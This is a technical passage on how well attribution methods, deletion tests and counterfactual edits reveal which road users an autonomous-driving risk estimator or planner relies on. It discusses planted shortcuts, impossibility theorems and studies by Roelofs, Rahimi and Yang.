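The method could reveal the tag if someone supplied an image containing it. But it also gave the tag some credit in clean networks that didn't use it, which could cause false alarms. This credit was as high as 0.77 for the dog photographs. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

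Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of untagged images don't alert anyone to the tag. A map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The two networks' maps do differ considerably, with a similarity of 0.35, but an engineer usually can't see this difference because they have only one network and no clean copy to compare it with.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants who hadn't been warned about shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty classifiers with any explanation method. Among those who had been warned, only participants using TCAV, which measures reliance on concepts a person defines in advance, conclusively rejected them. SmoothGrad was the only input-attribution method in the study, so the results may not carry over to Shapley values or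 to pictures of cars.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain the missing information, but in a form people can't see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones on simple images of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell which kind of network had produced an explanation, and tested the classifier on networks it had not seen.

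With attribution maps, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise. Guessing would be right half the time. Even on images without the cue, the classifier was right 84% to 90% of the time for the class associated with the cue, though only 59% to 69% of the time for the other classes.

This reply is convincing about the information but less helpful in practice, because training the classifier required 70 networks known to rely on a particular shortcut and 70 known not to. An engineer with one risk estimator and an unknown shortcut doesn't have those two sets of networks.

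### A trial with the number of tracked cars

A risk estimator could learn that crowded scenes are dangerous without learning which car is the danger. The following trial, which is a proposal, plants that shortcut in the left-turn scene:

1. Simulate several thousand left turns and record which ones end in a crash.
2. Add harmless cars, parked or driving away, until every crash scene has six tracked cars and every safe scene has three. Run the scenes again to confirm that the outcomes haven't changed.
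3. Build a control set from the same scenes, adding harmless cars at random regardless of the outcome.
4. Train ten networks on each set.
5. Take safe three-car scenes that a network rates as safe, add three harmless cars, and count how many it now rates as dangerous. Keep the shortcut networks above 85% and the control networks below 10%.
6. Compute attributions for both groups and give them, with the expectation sheet, to reviewers who don't know about the shortcut.

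Step 5 is essential because the dangerous car's motion also predicts the crash, so a network may learn to use the motion instead of the shortcut. If too few networks learn the shortcut, adding noise to the motion inputs during training should lead more of them to learn it.

Suppose one network ends up computing a risk of 0.1 times the number of cars. It has no separate input for the count and recognises a car by checking whether its place in the input list is filled. For a scene with six cars and a risk of 0.60, the methods should give these results:

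| Method | Expected result | How the shortcut could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, one player per car, compared with an empty road | 0.10 for every car, wherever it is | A reviewer checks only that car A has a clearly positive score |
| Integrated gradients, with zeros meaning an empty place | 0.10 per car, on whichever inputs show that the place is filled | If that input is distance, the reliance looks sensible |
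| Plain gradients | About 0 for every car, since moving a car slightly leaves its place filled | No car stands out |
| Conditional Shapley values | Probably extra credit for car A | In the training data, a dangerous car nearly always came with five others |
| Deletion curve | Falls by 0.10 per car in any order | Every ranking does equally well |

If the network also receives the number of cars as an input, it may rely on that number alone. The attribution then assigns the whole 0.60 to the count and none to the cars, so a picture that colours only the cars won't show what the estimate depends on. The engineer should therefore always report how much of the estimate the per-car scores leave out.

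The rule on the expectation sheet would catch the pure shortcut, because parked car C scores as much as car A, but it could miss a partial one. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.03 times the number of cars, plus 0.40 if car A is on a collision course. Car A then scores 0.43 and car C scores 0.03, which is 7% of A's score and within the one-tenth limit. The model would pass even though adding six harmless cars would raise the predicted risk by 0.18.

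The trial's result is the share of shortcut networks that reviewers reject minus the share of control networks they reject. If they reject both equally often, the attribution hasn't helped them. Success would show only that the method can reveal this kind of shortcut. It might still miss others, such as one based on the ego vehicle's absolute coordinates.

### What the impossibility results prove

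A more basic problem appears even with a single input. Suppose the car ahead is 20 metres away, the baseline gap is 60 metres, and the estimated risk is 0.1 at the baseline and 0.5 at the real gap. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference, so the gap must get a score of 0.4. Here are three estimators for which that is true:

| How the risk changes as the gap shrinks | Score of the gap | Risk if the car moves to 15 m |
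|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Rises to 0.60 at 30 m, then falls steadily | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Rises to 0.50 at 30 m, then stays level | 0.4 | 0.50 |

The score correctly accounts for the difference between 60 and 20 metres, but it doesn't show how the risk changes around 20 metres. It would be the same whether moving the car nearer raised the risk, lowered it or left it unchanged. An estimator that lowers the risk as the car gets nearer isn't necessarily absurd, because at a crossing a shorter distance can mean lower risk.

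Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. They assume that:

- the method is complete and linear, where linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone;
- the input can vary continuously around its real value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question;
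- the possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside that range and follow joined straight pieces outside it.

Integrated gradients and the SHAP family of Shapley methods meet the condition on the method, and ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the condition on the models.

Under these assumptions, a model can combine any score with any behaviour near the real input. A rule that uses only the score therefore can't distinguish a model whose risk rises from one whose risk falls when both have the same score. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise rising models at least 90% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to recognise falling ones more than 10% of the time. Ignoring the score and guessing "rising" 90% of the time would give the same guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of inputs, so adding up a car's scores doesn't avoid the problem.

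The theorem covers every model in the class, including networks that training might never produce, so the score could still be informative for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this in two ways. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, they proved that the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted which way the output moved and how sensitive it was to the change.

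Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. None of the datasets involved driving, so the error rate for a risk estimator is unknown. Still, the experiments show that the problem described by the theorem isn't limited to unusual networks.

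Some questions remain answerable. A gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change. For a linear model, all these methods recover the behaviour exactly. An engineer can also simply change the input and run the model again. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance of detecting sensitivity with n random trials as

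1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range of the change and ε is the smallest effect worth detecting. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five trials detect a sensitive input 92% of the time. Changing ten inputs together takes roughly 20,000 trials for over 90%, because the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The theorem also doesn't cover inputs with only two values, such as whether a car is present. If there is only one car and the baseline is an empty road, the car's Shapley value equals the effect of removing it, but this isn't guaranteed when there are several cars. Suppose the risk is 0.60 with either or both of two cars present, and 0 with neither. Each car then has a Shapley value of 0.30, even though removing only one of them wouldn't change the risk.

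### Attribution as a source of hypotheses

Attribution can still be useful for deciding what to test. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as one signal alongside other methods of debugging and validation. Adebayo and colleagues recommend attributions for confirming that a model relies on a visible shortcut when the engineer already suspects it and has inputs that contain it. Attributions that satisfy completeness also have a narrower use, because their scores add up exactly to the difference in predicted risk between the real scene and a stated baseline.

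This defence is reasonable, but how much attribution helps depends on how many inputs the model has. With six cars, SafeDQN's network receives 30 numbers describing them. Testing 20 values of each takes 600 runs of a small network, so an engineer can check every input separately without first ranking them by importance. Attribution is more useful for choosing which combinations of inputs to test, such as one car's position together with another's speed, because there are far too many to test them all.

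A shortlist is more necessary for a camera image, which has many thousands of pixels, than for the lane-change network, which has 448 inputs. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that every method did little better than guessing on images. An engineer working with images may need to test whole objects or regions instead of trusting a shortlist of pixels.

Wrongly leaving a car off a shortlist is also worse than wrongly including one. An attribution that wrongly highlights a parked car wastes one test, but if it gives a low score to a car the estimator relies on, the engineer may skip that car and miss the fault until the estimator is in use on the road. Every car on the expectation sheet therefore needs its own test, including those with scores near zero.

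## Changing the scene and watching the estimate

An engineer can find out whether an estimator relies on a car by changing that car in the input and running the estimator again. This avoids the risk of misreading attribution scores. The result can still mislead, because the estimate may respond to something odd about the edited scene instead of to the car.

### Deleting one car at a time

A deletion test compares the estimate for the full scene with the estimate for the same scene without one car:

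effect of car i = R(all cars) − R(all cars except i)

In the left-turn scene from the expectation sheet, deleting oncoming car A should bring the estimate close to zero, while deleting B, C or D should hardly change it. In SafeDQN, deleting a car means replacing the values in its slot with the filler values for an empty slot.

The deletion test is misleading when either of two cars would be enough to cause the danger. Suppose two cars block the ego vehicle's path and the estimated risk is the larger of their two threats. If each threat equals 1, deleting either car leaves the risk at 1, so the estimate seems to depend on neither. Adding either car to an empty road raises the risk from 0 to 1. The Shapley value averages each car's effect over both orders in which the cars can be added. The first car added raises the risk by 1 and the second by 0, so each car gets 0.5.

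| Measure | Both threats equal 1 | Car with threat 1, other car 0.6 | Car with threat 0.6, other car 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the car from the full scene | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Adding the car to an empty road | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

These numbers are all correct, because removing one car wouldn't make the ego vehicle safer and each car would be dangerous alone. To learn which cars the estimator responds to, an engineer should run both tests and, where they disagree, also delete cars in pairs. Six cars make only 15 pairs, and if the network is small, the engineer can run it on all 64 combinations of present and absent cars.

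### Deleting every agent that should not matter

Roelofs and colleagues used their human labels to run large-scale deletion tests. They tested three motion forecasters, which predict where the ego vehicle will go, rather than risk estimators: MultiPath++ (125 million parameters), Scene Transformer (15 million) and Wayformer (42 million). Each network predicts six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six, averaged over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds.

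To delete an agent, they marked its measurements as invalid at every time step and checked that each network then ignored it. They made four deletions, where "non-causal" means that none of the five labellers had marked the agent:

| Agents deleted | Average size of the change in error | Scenes in which MultiPath++ improved |
|---|---|---|
| All causal agents | 0.145 m | 42.7% |
| All non-causal agents | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
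| Random non-causal agents, as many as there are causal ones | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
| All agents that moved less than 0.1 m | 0.089 m | 51.0% |

The second column averages over six versions of the networks, some trained to forecast only the ego vehicle and some to forecast every agent. For the deletion of all non-causal agents, the versions compare as follows:

| Network | Original error | Error after deletion | Average size of the change | Change relative to original error |
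|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |
| MultiPath++, every agent | 0.900 m | 0.945 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| Scene Transformer, every agent, forecast jointly | 0.493 m | 0.504 m | 0.170 m | 34.5% |
| Scene Transformer, every agent, forecast separately | 0.305 m | 0.328 m | 0.081 m | 26.6% |

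The average error of MultiPath++ rose by only 5%, because improvements in some scenes cancelled most of the losses in others. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, ignoring its direction, which gives 37.5%. In most scenes the error changed by 0.1 metres or less, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as 8 metres. In one of the worst scenes, removing the irrelevant agents made MultiPath++ forecast a right turn in the middle of a straight road.

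Deleting all the non-causal agents changed the error almost as much as deleting the causal ones, but scenes contain far more non-causal agents. When equal numbers were deleted, the causal agents had nearly three times the effect. The networks therefore relied more on each causal agent, although the non-causal ones still affected the error.

Deleting causal agents should make a forecast fit the recorded path worse, because the recorded driver was reacting to them. On average it did, with the error of MultiPath++ rising from 0.376 to 0.425 metres, but the forecast improved in 42.7% of scenes, perhaps partly because most of the changes are tiny. A small shift in six forecasts is about as likely to bring the closest one nearer to the recorded path as to move it further away, and the share of scenes that improved is close to half for the two mildest deletions.

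Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the sensitivity to irrelevant agents. A network may have learned accidental patterns, and when they trained MultiPath++ well past its best point, it became more sensitive and slowed the ego vehicle needlessly on an emptied road. It may also have rarely seen such empty scenes in training. Or it may infer the road's position from the cars on it instead of from the map, which would explain forecasts that ignored the road layout after agents were deleted.

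Low sensitivity isn't necessarily a good sign. On a measure that compared the forecasts directly, Wayformer's output changed least when irrelevant agents were removed, but it also changed least when causal ones were.

A 0.1-metre shift in a forecast path does not show how far a risk estimate would move. An engineer could repeat the experiment on a risk estimator by deleting the agents that no labeller marked and counting how often this moves the estimate across the alarm threshold. The test needs no recorded outcome because it compares two outputs of the same model.

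### The objection about groups

Rahimi and colleagues object that this experiment removed agents in groups, although the labellers had judged them one at a time. A group can affect the driver's path even if no single member does. Removing the group should then change the forecast, but the benchmark counts that change as an error.

Their remedy is the paired simulation described earlier, which gives the true effect of removing one agent. They ran it for pedestrians in an open area, about 13 to a scene, and trained six forecasting models on the results. For each agent i, they compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the simulated path:

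error for agent i = | ‖ŷ − ŷᵢ‖ − Eᵢ |

Here ŷ is the forecast for the full scene, ŷᵢ is the forecast without agent i, and Eᵢ is the true effect, the average distance between the two simulated paths. The six models' average errors ranged from 0.024 to 0.049 for agents with almost no true effect, from 0.330 to 0.723 for agents with a direct effect, and from 0.354 to 0.724 for agents with an indirect effect. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that recent models already handle irrelevant agents fairly well and that their main weakness is underestimating the effects of relevant ones.

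The part of this conclusion about irrelevant agents is weaker than it looks. Rahimi and colleagues counted an agent as non-causal if its true effect was below 0.02, so a model that ignored every agent would have an error below 0.02 on these agents and beat all six models. Their result doesn't contradict the original experiment, in which deleting fewer irrelevant agents also had a much smaller effect. The two studies examined different road users and models, and Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effects of groups of agents.

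The method suits risk estimators well, at least in a simulator. Suppose the ego vehicle crashes in 30% of simulated runs with a certain car present and in 5% without it, while the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.20 when the engineer deletes the car. The car's true effect is 0.25 and its estimated effect is 0.40, so the estimator overestimates the effect by 0.15. The same comparison works for groups if the engineer also runs the simulation without the whole group. For SafeDQN's risk network, the simulated ego vehicle would have to drive as safely as possible after its first action, because the network's estimate assumes this.

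### Adding a car that should be irrelevant

Makansi and colleagues added random agents to the scenes given to their forecasting networks. Adding each agent required only one new link in the graph. A random agent should get a Shapley value close to zero.

On the pedestrian, campus and driving datasets, the networks passed the test, but they made almost no use of the real neighbours either. A network that uses no neighbours would also pass, so the test is informative only alongside evidence that the network uses real neighbours when they matter. The basketball result is more convincing because the real players contributed clearly more than the random one did.

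For a risk estimator, an engineer should measure how much the estimate changes rather than how much an input contributes to accuracy, because the test needs to catch false alarms set off by irrelevant cars. The engineer also shouldn't place the added car at random, because it may land in the ego vehicle's path and be a real danger. Parked cars well clear of the road and cars driving away are safer choices. Adding several of them, one at a time, also shows whether the estimate rises with the number of cars.

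In networks that average over neighbours, adding a harmless car can lower the risk estimate by diluting a dangerous car's contribution to the average, so a small change in the estimate isn't always a sign of a shortcut. Adding the same harmless car to a scene without any danger helps to separate this dilution from a response to the harmless car itself.

### Moving a car and sweeping one quantity

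Deleting a car shows whether it affects the estimate, but not whether the estimator uses its motion correctly. An engineer can check this by moving the car through a range of positions and plotting the estimate.

In the left-turn scene, car A is a danger only if it starts between about 21 and 47 metres from the crossing point. As we move A's starting point back from 10 to 60 metres, the estimate should therefore rise and then fall, whereas an estimator that relies on distance would give its highest estimate at 10 metres. Varying the starting distance this way would also distinguish between the three estimators that gave the gap an attribution of 0.4.

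Every input that depends on A's position has to change with it. For SafeDQN, that means the two coordinates, the distance and the angle. If a network receives several past positions, the whole track has to move, or the car will seem to jump.

de Gelder and colleagues carried out a systematic version of this test on their crash-probability measure. They took ten values of each of five inputs, which makes 100,000 combinations, and calculated the slope of the estimate with respect to each input at every one. They then compared the signs of the slopes with the five expected trends, using the hardest braking the car can achieve in place of road grip.

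| Input | Expected slope | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Largest slope in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed, per m/s | Positive | 0.0000 | 0.0114 | 0.1495 | −0.0035 |
| Ego vehicle's speed, per m/s | Positive | −0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0524 | −0.0030 |
| Reaction time, per s | Positive | 0.0000 | 0.0605 | 0.6765 | −0.0180 |
| Gap, per m | Negative | −0.0645 | −0.0070 | 0.0000 | 0.0010 |
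| Hardest braking, per m/s² | Negative | −0.0880 | −0.0054 | 0.0000 | 0.0037 |

The measure passes because the slopes in the wrong direction are tiny. De Gelder and colleagues suggest that the exceptions for closing speed come from numerical approximation.

Much of this success is easy to achieve, though, because an estimate that barely changes can hardly violate the expected trend. The estimate is nearly flat wherever a crash is almost certain or almost impossible. At half of the combinations, the slope for the ego vehicle's speed was 0.0001 or less, so driving 10 metres per second faster would add at most about 0.001 to the crash probability if that slope held. Counting the signs only where the estimate responds noticeably to the input would be more informative.

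The method also smooths the estimate over roughly one step of the grid, which is 2.8 metres for the gap, so it would hide a narrower dip. A neural network isn't smoothed this way, so its slope at a single point may reflect a small local fluctuation. A decision tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. For both models, changing the gap by a realistic amount, such as 1 or 2 metres, works better than calculating a slope.

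### Small errors in position

Sensors and trackers report each car's position with some error, so the estimate shouldn't change much when a position shifts by a few tenths of a metre, unless the danger does too. Where the estimate is smooth, its change is roughly the slope times the position error. At its steepest, de Gelder and colleagues' measure falls by 0.1076 for each extra metre of gap, so an error of 0.3 metres would change it by about 0.03. At the median slope, the same error would change it by 0.002.

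For a network, a more reliable test is to make 100 copies of the scene, shift the cars in each copy by errors typical of the tracker, and record how widely the risk estimates spread and how many cross the alarm threshold. Shifting one car at a time shows which car causes the spread.

If the network receives a history of positions, adding an independent error to each frame also changes the apparent speed. Such errors of 0.3 metres in two frames a tenth of a second apart imply a false speed of around 4 metres per second, and the estimate may react to it. Shifting the whole track by the same amount avoids this. If the real tracker produces frame-by-frame noise, the engineer can test that separately.

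High sensitivity is not necessarily a fault, as Schmidt and colleagues pointed out about SafeDQN. Running the same shifts in a simulator can show whether it is justified. If they barely change the simulated crash rate but move the estimate from 0.2 to 0.7, the estimator is too sensitive.

### Searching for a change that flips the verdict

A what-if, or counterfactual, explanation describes a small change to the input that would alter the model's output in a chosen way. Nahata and colleagues generated these explanations from decision trees. Their method starts at the leaf that produced the prediction, finds the nearest leaf with a different outcome, and lists the conditions that lead there. For a random forest that predicts a risk score, it uses only the tree whose prediction is the median, so users have to run the full forest on the changed input before they can rely on the explanation.

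Their main example is the scene with the stationary ego vehicle, where the one-second forest gave a slow agent a risk of 0.4922. The explanation for getting the risk below 0.3 included raising the agent's speed above 6.794 metres per second. When Nahata and colleagues set it to 7, the predicted risk fell to 0.2614. They explain that the agent was moving ahead of the ego vehicle, so more speed took it further away.

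The numbers fit that explanation reasonably well. The agent's original speed was below 5.22 metres per second, so at 7 metres per second it would travel over 1.78 metres further in one second. The label is a bell-shaped function of distance with a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the label equals exp(−d²/50), scores of 0.4922 and 0.2614 correspond to distances of about 6.0 and 8.2 metres, a difference of 2.2 metres.

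If the same agent were driving towards the ego vehicle, extra speed would bring it closer and should raise the score. At a crossing, the effect depends on how much speed the agent gains. Car A in the left turn would still hit the ego vehicle if it drove at 16 metres per second, but would pass in front of it at any speed above 21. A what-if explanation therefore makes sense only for a particular geometry, and "a faster agent lowers the risk" should never be used as a general description of the model.

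The edited input may also describe an impossible scene. Many of the forest's other inputs, including the relative velocity and the loom rates, depend on the agent's speed, and Nahata and colleagues don't say that they recalculated these. With the ego vehicle standing still, the relative speed should equal the agent's speed, so changing only one of them makes the two inconsistent. Recalculating the dependent inputs and running the forest again would show whether the estimate still drops to 0.2614.

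Some what-if explanations are also of little use to a driver. In another example, the agent would count as low risk if it drove faster than 23.5 metres per second, but the ego vehicle can't control the agent's speed. In the five-second example, moving the ego vehicle's own destination lowered the predicted risk from 0.3853 to 0.2754, which a planner could act on. Both kinds of explanation are useful for checking the model.

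For a neural network, a program can search for the smallest change that brings the estimate below the threshold. The program should vary physical quantities, such as one car's position or speed, and recalculate the inputs that depend on them. If it can change every input independently, it may find a combination of tiny changes that doesn't correspond to any real traffic situation.

Several changes should flip the verdict in the left-turn scene:

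- moving car A back by 12 metres or forward by 14;
- slowing car A from 14 to 10.5 metres per second, or speeding it up to more than 21;
- changing the ego vehicle's speed from 6 to below 4 or above 8 metres per second.

Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the engineer weighs a metre against a metre per second, so it is better to search for the smallest change of each kind. If moving parked car C half a metre further from the road flips the verdict, the estimator has a fault, but a search over all the cars might stop at car A and miss it.

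### Scenes that could not occur

Any edit can create a scene unlike anything in the training data, where the estimate may be arbitrary. Roelofs and colleagues found that sensitivity grew with the share of agents they removed. This could equally be because the models relied on irrelevant agents or because removing more agents made the scenes less like the training data.

Deleting even one vehicle from a recording can leave its effects on other drivers in place. If an engineer deletes the first car of a queue, the second car still brakes, now for no visible reason. If the risk estimate stays high, the estimator may be responding sensibly to that braking, so the result doesn't show that it never used the first car. In a simulator, the other drivers can react to the change, as in Rahimi and colleagues' paired scenes. For recorded traffic, it helps to make the smallest edit that can answer the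 question, and to compare each result with the results of same-sized edits that should make no difference.

Edited scenes are less unusual for a network that has trained on similar ones. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary agents while training the version of MultiPath++ that forecasts every agent, the average change caused by removing non-causal agents fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. The network's error on unedited scenes also fell, from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. In a separate experiment, dropping agents that people had labelled non-causal helped less, reducing the change from 0.150 to 0.138 metres. Training on more data also reduced the change, which was 0.448 metres for a network trained on a tenth of the data.

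### Building the physics into the model

Instead of checking afterwards that an estimator follows the expected trends, its designers can build some of them in. FutureRisk, the model that Luo and colleagues use to grade completed drives, does this in part. It starts from a formula for the time a driver needs to stay safe:

safety time = reaction time + closing speed / available deceleration + a margin for uncertainty

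A network then adjusts this time to the situation, but the median must stay between half and twice the formula's result. In an invented example with a reaction time of 1 second, a closing speed of 12 metres per second, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.5 seconds, the formula gives 3.5 seconds, so the median can be anywhere from 1.75 to 7 seconds.

This limits how far the safety time can stray from the formula, but it doesn't guarantee that the safety time rises with closing speed. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the formula gives 2.5 seconds, which the network could double to 5. At 12 metres per second, the formula gives 3.5 seconds, which the network could halve to 1.75. Both changes are within the permitted range, but together they would make the safety time fall as the closing speed rose. The part of the model that predicts when a critical event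 will occur has no such physical limit. A final learned correction is bounded, but it could still change a risk of 0.10 to anything from about 0.015 to 0.45. FutureRisk therefore still needs the sweep tests.

Deletion is easy to interpret in FutureRisk because each agent has a separate risk, so deleting one leaves the others' risks unchanged and can never raise the total. But deleting a high-risk agent may lower the total only slightly if another high-risk agent remains. Two agents with risks of 0.9 give a total of 0.99, and deleting either lowers it only to 0.90. The total also grows with the number of agents, so ten parked cars with a risk of 0.02 each would give a total of 0.18. Luo and colleagues therefore compare drives only when the surrounding agents are the same.

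A stricter design would make it impossible for the estimate to rise as the gap grows, for example by restricting the signs of the network's weights. This is safe only if the trend holds in every situation the estimator will face. It would be reasonable for a model that only handles car-following, but a mistake for one that also handles the left turn, where moving car A from 10 to 35 metres away should raise the estimate.

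Rahimi and colleagues take a less rigid approach. They remove agents from simulated scenes and use the results as extra training data, penalising the network if removing an agent with a small true effect changes its internal representation more than removing one with a large effect. On real recordings of pedestrians, this reduced the average forecasting error from 0.517 to 0.494 metres, even though all the causal information came from the simulator. The same training could teach a risk estimator which cars matter, provided the simulated crashes resemble real ones. The engineer would then need different scenes for testing, because the estimator would be expected to do well on the kind of deletion it was trained on.

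## Checking models that work from camera images

An engineer can delete a car from SafeDQN's input by emptying the car's slot. A planner that works from camera images instead receives pixels, often from six cameras around the ego vehicle, and many such planners return a path without a risk estimate. To find out which road users the planner relies on, an engineer has to match image regions to road users, paint over part of an image, and measure the effect on the path.

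### Regions, painted patches and paths

Matching regions to road users is fairly easy in a dataset with annotated positions. nuScenes gives a three-dimensional box for each road user, so a program can project the box into every camera image and add up the attribution inside its outline to get a score for each car. However, outlines overlap where one car hides part of another, and the same car can appear in two cameras. A car 10 metres away also covers about 16 times as many pixels as the same car at 40 metres, so the near car would rank first even if the attribution were spread evenly over the image. Reporting the average score per pixel next to the total makes this effect of size easy to spot.

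Painting over a car causes more problems than emptying a slot. A grey patch looks different from empty road, may not have appeared in the planner's training data, and still shows the car's position by its outline. Many planners also keep information from earlier frames in memory. Xiong and colleagues ran four of them with this memory carried over between frames, as the official test programs do. If an engineer paints over a car only in the latest frame, such a planner may still have the car in memory, so the patch has to cover the car in all the earlier frames too.

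The output is also harder to interpret. The four planners each return six positions for the next three seconds, and the usual measure of an effect is how far the path moves. A shift of 1 metre further along a clear lane counts the same as 1 metre sideways into a cyclist. An attribution of the path therefore explains where the car will go, but the danger of that path needs a separate measure, such as the smallest gap between the path and any road user.

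### Searching for the regions behind a path

In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues cut the six images into small patches of similar neighbouring pixels and put the patches from all the cameras into one pool. They score any set S of patches in two ways:

sufficiency of S = −(distance between the path planned from S alone and the original path)

necessity of S = distance between the path planned without S and the original path

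The total score is a weighted sum of the sufficiency and necessity scores. In an invented example, the patches showing the car ahead are enough to reproduce the path to within 0.4 metres, and removing them shifts it by 2.5 metres. With both weights set to 1, the total is 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1. Yang and colleagues use both scores because either one alone can be misleading. A set of patches with high sufficiency but low necessity may be redundant background. If necessity is high but sufficiency is low, removing the patches may only have disturbed the planner.

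A full search would add one patch at a time, running the planner to test every remaining patch at each step. To save time, the method first merges neighbouring patches into groups and ranks the groups. It then ranks the patches within each group while keeping higher-ranked groups visible. A patch's attribution is how much it raises the total score when it is added. Unlike a Shapley value, this attribution uses only one order of adding patches, so if two patches carry the same information, the one added first can receive most of the attribution.

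Yang and colleagues compared the method with RISE, which covers random parts of the images, and with EAGLE, which runs the full patch-by-patch search. They used insertion and deletion curves, which add or remove the highest-ranked regions first, on 1,000 moments from nuScenes:

| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
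| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| BridgeAD | Coarse-to-fine | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| UniAD | Coarse-to-fine | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| GenAD | Coarse-to-fine | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

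The coarse-to-fine search beats RISE throughout and comes fairly close to EAGLE, especially on deletion. Some of its lead over RISE is expected, because insertion and deletion curves measure nearly the same things as the sufficiency and necessity scores that guide the search. All three methods paint over regions in the same way, so the comparison can't show whether the painting itself distorts the planner's output.

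Even the fastest method takes about 3 minutes per moment on GenAD and 21 on UniAD. Processing all 6,019 annotated moments in the nuScenes validation set one after another would take about 88 days on UniAD. The method can therefore help with offline review but is too slow to use in a moving car.

### Three statistics as a warning signal

Yang and colleagues did not check whether the highlighted regions showed the right road users. They reduced each attribution map to three numbers and tested whether these predicted bad plans. They first dropped the signs of the scores and rescaled the sizes to add up to 1, so each pixel has a share p. The three numbers are:

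- attribution entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when a few pixels hold most of the attribution;
- spatial variance, the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre within each camera image, which is low when the attribution sits in one spot;
- the Gini coefficient across cameras, which is 0 when all six hold equal shares and 0.83 when one camera holds everything.

A planner that relies on one small area may be fragile, because dirt on a lens or a passing lorry could hide that area. Yang and colleagues fitted simple regression models that combine the three numbers to predict the path error and whether the planned path leads to a collision. The path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's. They count a collision when the planned path would make the ego vehicle overlap an annotated obstacle.

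| Test | Measure | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted and tested on all scenes | Collision AUROC | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Fitted and tested on all scenes | Correlation with path error | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| Tested on held-out scenes | Collision AUROC | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.779 |
| Tested on held-out scenes | Correlation with path error | 0.298 | 0.322 | 0.343 |
| Maps from RISE instead | Collision AUROC | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
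| Maps from RISE instead | Correlation with path error | 0.205 | 0.226 | 0.292 |

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC reported for Nahata and colleagues' forest, and guessing would score 0.5. The held-out figures are averages over 20 random splits, each with a fifth of the scenes kept for testing, and are no worse than the other figures. The signal is also present with a different attribution method, though it is weaker.

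A correlation of 0.30 with path error is modest. When Yang and colleagues flagged the tenth of held-out plans with the highest predicted error, they caught 40% to 42% of the tenth with the highest actual error. Flagging plans at random would catch 10%, but the model still missed more than half of these high-error plans.

The statistic that best predicted collisions also depended on the planner. It was entropy for BridgeAD and UniAD, and spatial variance for GenAD. The published tables reverse signs where necessary so that a larger value always means more risk, so they don't show whether failure went with narrow or widely spread attribution. The argument about fragility depends on knowing which it was.

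### When ten scene variables do better

If crowded scenes both change the attribution and cause bad plans, the statistics might only be an indirect measure of how many cars are present. Yang and colleagues tested this with three measures of the number and layout of visible objects, which predicted collisions with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64. They then tried ten other variables, including the ego vehicle's speed, the number of objects within 5 metres and the number of approaching vehicles.

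| Predictors of path error | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scene and motion variables | 0.071 | 0.405 | 0.025 |
| Three attribution statistics | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
| Both together | 0.332 | 0.478 | 0.309 |

On UniAD, the ten variables predicted path error better than attribution did. Nearly all of their advantage came from the ego vehicle's speed, which alone had a correlation of 0.399 with path error. A faster car covers more ground in three seconds, so the same relative mistake produces a larger error in metres. Adding attribution to the variables raised the correlation to 0.478. Attribution still predicted collisions better than the variables did, at 0.770 compared with 0.689.

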